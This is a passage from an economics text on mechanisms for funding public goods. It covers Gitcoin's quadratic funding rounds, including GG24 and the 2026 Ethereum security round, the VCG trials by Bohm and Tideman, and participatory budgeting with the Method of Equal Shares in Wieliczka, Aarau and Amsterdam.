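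Buterin judged the outcome by his own knowledge of the projects and acknowledged that this was subjective. He found the top of the list reasonable. He also thought the donors had corrected the Ethereum Foundation's mistake of giving too little to education and community projects. He was surprised that the developer of a simple, easy-to-use wallet did so well, but decided that technical experts like himself probably undervalued such products.

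Two results disappointed him. Only 18 people gave to the fund that maintained Gitcoin, although every donor used the platform, so the other donors were free riding on a system meant to overcome free riding. The fund received $1,119 in gifts, $202 in matching and about $1,000 in tips.

The other disappointment was the gap in matching between Prysm and Nimbus, two programs that do the same job for Ethereum. Prysm received $3,848 in gifts and $8,566 in matching, while Nimbus received $1,129 and $496. Each dollar given to Prysm drew about five times as much matching as a dollar given to Nimbus. The formula is supposed to favour projects that serve more people, but Buterin found it hard to argue that Prysm was more of a public good. He thought part of the gap came from unequal attention, since a team that doubles its donors through marketing can quadruple its funding. He suggested trying an exponent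 of 1.5 instead of 2 in the formula, which would weaken this effect but also leave Ana, Ben and Chloe's project well short of the efficient level.

The rounds grew to $4.4 million by GR15 in 2022, and their problems grew too. *Gitcoin Grants Rounds*, a history that an AI model compiled from Gitcoin's forum, reports complaints in late 2021 that one project had taken about 65% of the money in its category. Gitcoin then capped each project's share of the match at 2.5%. After the wave of fake accounts in GR14, it added stronger identity checks and later CO-QF, so the original formula no longer determined a project's match on its own.

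### Why Gitcoin stopped relying on one rule

Some of the problems came from distributing money in scheduled rounds, so a different funding formula wouldn't fix them. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding* describes two-week campaigns that exhausted donors and projects, money that sat idle between rounds, and developers who didn't know whether they would be paid next time.

Quadratic funding also depends on what donors can see. In one of the 2025 rounds, money went mainly to analytics and other visible tools, and Gitcoin cites the conclusion that quadratic funding alone is "insufficient for reaching deeper, less visible layers" of infrastructure. Most people who depend on a component like Ingress NGINX never deal with it directly, so they don't know what another dollar for it would be worth to them.

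In its GG24 round, which began in October 2025 and ran partly into 2026, Gitcoin let separate teams choose rules for six areas.

| Area | Money available | Main rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer tools and infrastructure | $600,000 | Deep Funding, quadratic funding |
| Targeted development and adoption | $450,000 | Conviction voting, retroactive funding |
| Public goods research and development | $332,500 | Conviction voting, retroactive funding |
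| Privacy | $150,000 | Quadratic funding with secret votes |
| Interoperability and analytics | $150,000 | Quadratic funding |
| Information finance | $125,000 | Conditional markets |

Under conviction voting, a vote counts for more the longer a voter leaves it on a proposal. Retroactive funding pays for results a project has already delivered, and conditional markets let people bet on what would happen if a project received money. The two rounds of quadratic funding with public donations together had $300,000, about a sixth of the total.

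We can't tell from GG24 which of these rules works best. Each area had its own projects, teams and budget, so a better result in one area could have come from something other than the rule. A fair comparison would apply several rules to the same projects.

Gitcoin also wanted outside partners to contribute more. *Gitcoin 2026 Strategy* puts the outside share of GG24's funding at 54% and sets a target of 60% to 70%. But outside partners contributed $632,500 and Gitcoin contributed $1.175 million, so the outside share was 35%. The 54% figure is the partners' money divided by Gitcoin's contribution instead of by the total.

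According to its *2026 strategy*, Gitcoin planned to focus its next round, GG25, on a single area and combine grants with investments. Investments could make the programme last longer, but they favour projects that can earn revenue, which pure public goods can't.

### Who decides in a matched round

Giveth, a donation platform, ran the two software rounds in GG24. In *GG24 OSS QF on Giveth Retrospective*, Luz (2025) compares them with the two previous Gitcoin rounds for open-source software.

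| Round | Matching pool | Donations | Donors | Donated per matching dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GG22, late 2024 | $1,518,000 | $294,972 | 28,190 | 19 cents |
| GG23, April 2025 | $600,000 | $95,278 | 9,991 | 16 cents |
| GG24, October 2025 | $300,000 | $36,657 | 1,286 | 12 cents |

The number of donors fell by 95% in a year. Luz points to the move to a new platform, tired donors, weak crypto markets and a drop in the number of projects from 496 to 64. Donor counts also depend on how many accounts are genuine, so they are a poor measure of public interest.

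Donors supplied only 11% of the money that GG24's software projects received. That share mostly reflects how much the sponsor decided to put in, because the pool was fixed in advance. It doesn't mean that the formula failed, since the pool would supply most of the money under full matching too. In a Giveth round early in 2025 with a $100,000 pool, donors gave 54 cents per matching dollar.

In theory, quadratic funding produces both the right total amount of funding and the right division of it among projects. In GG24, donors had little say over the total. The average donor gave $28.50, and there was $233 of matching money per donor, so doubling every gift would have raised total funding by only 11%. The gifts mainly affected how the matching money was divided.

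The organisers narrowed that vote by choosing the eligible projects and capping each one's match. *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* (2025) shows that ten projects in the developer tools round reached the cap of $10,000, which used up half of the pool. They included Human Passport, which had 604 donors, and DeVouch, which had 29. More donors would not have increased either project's match. Human Passport also provides the identity scores that donors needed for their gifts to count, so many of its supporters had probably used it shortly before donating.

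The eligibility rules could affect a project's matching money more than its ability to attract gifts did. A founder of Recon, a security tool, complained that his project ranked fifth in donations but 28th in matching money. A Giveth organiser replied that only nine of Recon's donations, worth about $150, had met the conditions for matching. Four of the nine came from people who gave to no other project, and CO-QF discounts such gifts heavily. These rules may well have kept out fake accounts.

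### The 2026 security round

A larger round followed in spring 2026, with money left over from the 2016 theft from The DAO, an investment fund that ran on Ethereum. Some of the recovered money was never claimed, and a new fund now holds more than 75,000 ETH of it. Gitcoin's *TheDAO Security Fund* (2026) estimates that staking most of that ETH, which means locking it up to help run the network, will earn about $8 million a year for Ethereum's security.

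The fund put 500 ETH into its first quadratic funding round, which Giveth ran, and other sponsors brought the pool to 637 ETH, or roughly $1.3 million. According to EtherWorld's *Ethereum Security QF Round Closes With Record 637 ETH Matching Pool* (2026), 3,934 donors gave more than $315,000 to 134 projects. They gave about 25 cents for each dollar of matching funds, twice as much as in GG24. EtherWorld was Giveth's media partner for the round, so its praise is weaker evidence than its figures.

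The round gave verified security professionals four times as much weight as other donors in the matching calculation. Of the 200 professionals, 172 took part, making up 4% of donors. If everyone had given the same amount, they would have had about 15% of the total weight.

Expert weights are meant for cases where ordinary donors can't judge the work, but they change what the formula measures. If the allocator counted each dollar from Chloe as four when calculating the match, she would do best to give 16 dollars instead of 4. Funding would rise from 100 dollars to 256, although the project would be no more useful than before, and the group's net benefit would fall from 100 dollars to 64. The extra weight helps only if Chloe knows something about the project's value that the others have missed.

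Some of the experts were also giving away other people's money. According to Giveth's *A Month Focused on Ethereum Security*, the security company CertiK provided $50,000 for the experts to donate. EtherWorld reports that gifts clustered at 1 to 2 dollars and again at 100 to 500 dollars, and it attributes the second cluster to donors with strong convictions. CertiK's money may explain part of that cluster, since $50,000 divided equally among 200 people would be $250 each. The efficiency proof for quadratic funding doesn't cover gifts of someone else's money, because it assumes that donors give their own.

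The proof also assumes that donors can predict the match. Here the trading firm Wintermute added $200,000 after donations had closed, so no donor could take it into account.

The organisers limited each project to 5% of the pool, about 32 ETH, and guaranteed every accepted project at least a third of an ETH. Projects above the minimum funded this guarantee in proportion to their match. Because each entry has its own cap and guarantee, these rules give a team a reason to present one project as two, which the pure formula doesn't. Four of the ten best-funded projects carried the name of SEAL, a security organisation. They do different work, from emergency response to certification, so this isn't evidence of gaming, but a limit per organisation would have been harder to get around.

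Giveth announced a full retrospective and published a dashboard where anyone can change settings, such as the expert weights or the cap, and see how the matches would shift. The dashboard uses the gifts people actually made, so it can't show what they would have given under different rules.

### Trials related to VCG

*Estimating the demand for public goods* (Bohm, 1972) was an early test of honest reporting with real payments. It compared five ways of asking people what a public good was worth to them. The group made a real decision, and people had to pay when the rule required it. Bohm concluded that economists might have exaggerated the danger of misreporting.

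That result is more encouraging for an allocator that asks people directly than for one that deals with assistants told to keep their principals' bills low.

In Tideman (1983), *An experiment in the demand-revealing process*, student fraternities used VCG to make their own decisions. Groups of 10 to 60 people found the rule time-consuming but not otherwise difficult. Many liked being able to express how strongly they felt, but others strongly resisted giving up one person, one vote.

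VCG and majority rule reached different decisions in about a tenth of the cases. By the members' own reports, VCG's decisions improved the outcome by 2.25% of the net benefit that fully efficient decisions would have produced, but the pivotal taxes came to 3.04% of that benefit. Unless the group can use the tax money, its members would have done slightly better with majority rule. In the running example, majority rule also comes out ahead of VCG once the taxes are counted.

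Tideman expected the taxes to shrink as a share of the benefit in larger groups, and assistants could do the time-consuming part. So the trial is weaker evidence against using VCG in a city than in a fraternity. The objection to unequal votes would remain and might be stronger in a city, where richer residents could report much larger sums.

### Relatives of Lindahl pricing

Many American towns charge property owners for a new pavement or sewer in proportion to the estimated benefit to each property. These special assessments resemble Lindahl prices, but the town estimates the benefit from something like the length of the plot along the street instead of asking each owner how much pavement she would want at her price. An owner therefore can't lower her bill by pretending to dislike pavements, but she also pays the full charge if she has no use for one.

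Some European cities divide a fixed budget using a more closely related mechanism, the Method of Equal Shares. Each voter gets an equal part of the budget, which the city can spend only on projects she voted for. Suppose ten voters share 1,000 dollars. Six vote for a playground that costs 600 dollars and a skate park that costs 400, and the other four vote for benches that cost 400. The usual rule funds the projects with the most votes, so the city would build the playground and the skate park. Under Equal Shares, the playground uses up the six voters' 600 dollars, and the other four voters' 400 dollars pays for the benches.

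As in a Lindahl equilibrium, nobody pays for a project she doesn't want. But a project's supporters normally all pay the same amount, however much each values it. The city provides the actual money, so these payments exist only in the calculation.

The Polish town of Wieliczka was the first to use the method, in April 2023, for a budget of 1 million złoty (about 220,000 euros). Flis, Faliszewski and colleagues counted the 6,586 ballots again under the usual rule in *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023* (2023).

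| | Equal Shares | Usual rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Projects funded | 30 | 23 |
| Voters who got nothing they had voted for | 18% | 28% |
| Funded projects that the average voter had chosen | 1.61 | 1.47 |
| Greatest distance from a resident to a funded project | 3.4 km | 6.1 km |

This is a clear improvement on every measure. However, the team includes researchers who developed the method, and people might have voted differently if they had known the usual rule would apply.

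Each voter's equal share of the budget was about 151 złoty. Half of the voters had chosen only one project, so much of their money would have stayed unspent. To use more of the budget, the town's software repeated the calculation with larger and larger imaginary shares. It stopped at 313 złoty per voter, when the winning projects cost a total of 995,079 złoty.

One of the losing projects was a nature trail costing 100,000 złoty. Its supporters had only 93,900 left after helping to pay for more popular projects, especially one to replant green areas. So a voter who cared most about the trail still had a reason to free ride. She could leave the replanting off her ballot, since it would probably win anyway, and save her share for the trail.

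Aarau in Switzerland used Equal Shares two months later to divide 50,000 francs. Each voter distributed ten points among at least three of 33 projects. The method funded 17 projects, compared with seven under the usual rule, and every district received something, according to *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023). About 1,800 of the town's 22,000 residents voted, and the method gave equal influence only to them.

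*An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (2023) recounted 35 votes and found that Equal Shares made the outcome more equal but lowered average satisfaction. This may differ from the Wieliczka result partly because the studies used different measures. Flis and colleagues counted projects, so a flower bed counted as much as a park, which favors a method that funds many small projects. The Amsterdam analysis also considered project costs. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises* (2024) found that Equal Shares often drops one of the four most popular projects that the usual rule would have funded.

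One would expect these drawbacks from giving every voter equal influence, and a city may reasonably accept them. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) reports that Świecie in Poland, Assen in the Netherlands and Winterthur in Switzerland have since used the method.

A smaller experiment combined the method with discussion. In *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), 38 residents awarded 378,901 Swiss francs to 43 of 121 cultural proposals. Each resident had an equal budget, and groups that had discussed particular kinds of impact had their own budgets. That was almost 10,000 francs per resident, compared with about 28 francs per voter in Aarau, so the residents had much more reason to study the proposals. An allocator could similarly ask a small sample of principals for careful judgements, though the others would have to accept being represented by a sample.

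### True values and real benefits

None of these deployments measured how much people valued the projects. The organizers had only donations to go on in Gitcoin's case and ballots in Wieliczka's, but an economist can say that Ana, Ben and Chloe's project should get 100 dollars because the example gives their values of a.

If people gave what the theory predicts, their donations would show how much they value each project. A donor who cares twice as much at the margin should give four times as much, so gifts should vary widely. In the security round, however, many gifts clustered at 1 to 2 dollars, which suggests that many people gave a token amount instead. A token gift still shows that the donor supports a project, but it is little evidence of how much the project matters to them.

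Judging projects afterwards is easier than predicting their value, but it is still hard. Over four rounds, Optimism has distributed more than 71 million of its tokens to reward past work. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding* reports that the 24 voters in the first round couldn't tell how much more one project had achieved than another. By the third round, voters had too much to evaluate. In the fourth, Optimism relied on numerical measures, which reduced the work but favoured projects whose effects were easy to count.

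In the discussion of that paper, one of its authors proposes tracking simpler things for now, such as how quickly money reaches projects, how long applications take and how many developers leave when their funding ends. These figures would help an operator run a better programme, but a project can keep all its developers and still produce something nobody needs.

To find out what a grant achieved, a sponsor has to know what would have happened without it. A sponsor with more good applications than money could draw lots among those near the cut-off, then compare the winners with the losers a year later. For software, it could count how many projects in each group still fixed security flaws promptly. Choosing by lottery would sacrifice little, since the sponsor had no strong reason to prefer one of these projects to another.

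True values are harder to measure, but an allocator can try to bracket them. It randomly splits the principals into two groups and asks everyone what the project is worth to them. Members of the first group pay in proportion to their answers, so they have a reason to understate. Members of the second all pay the same fee, so those who want the project have a reason to overstate. The true average should lie between the two groups' average answers. Bohm used this method with Swedish local governments that were deciding whether to buy housing statistics (*Revealing demand for an actual public good*, 1984).

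If the assistants were honest, the two averages would be close and the allocator could rely on either. If the assistants exploited each rule, the averages would be far apart. For example, Ana's assistant would report a = 2.5 under Lindahl pricing and a = 10 under equal shares, when her true a is 5. The allocator could infer a good deal about the assistants' behavior from that gap, but little about Ana's true value.
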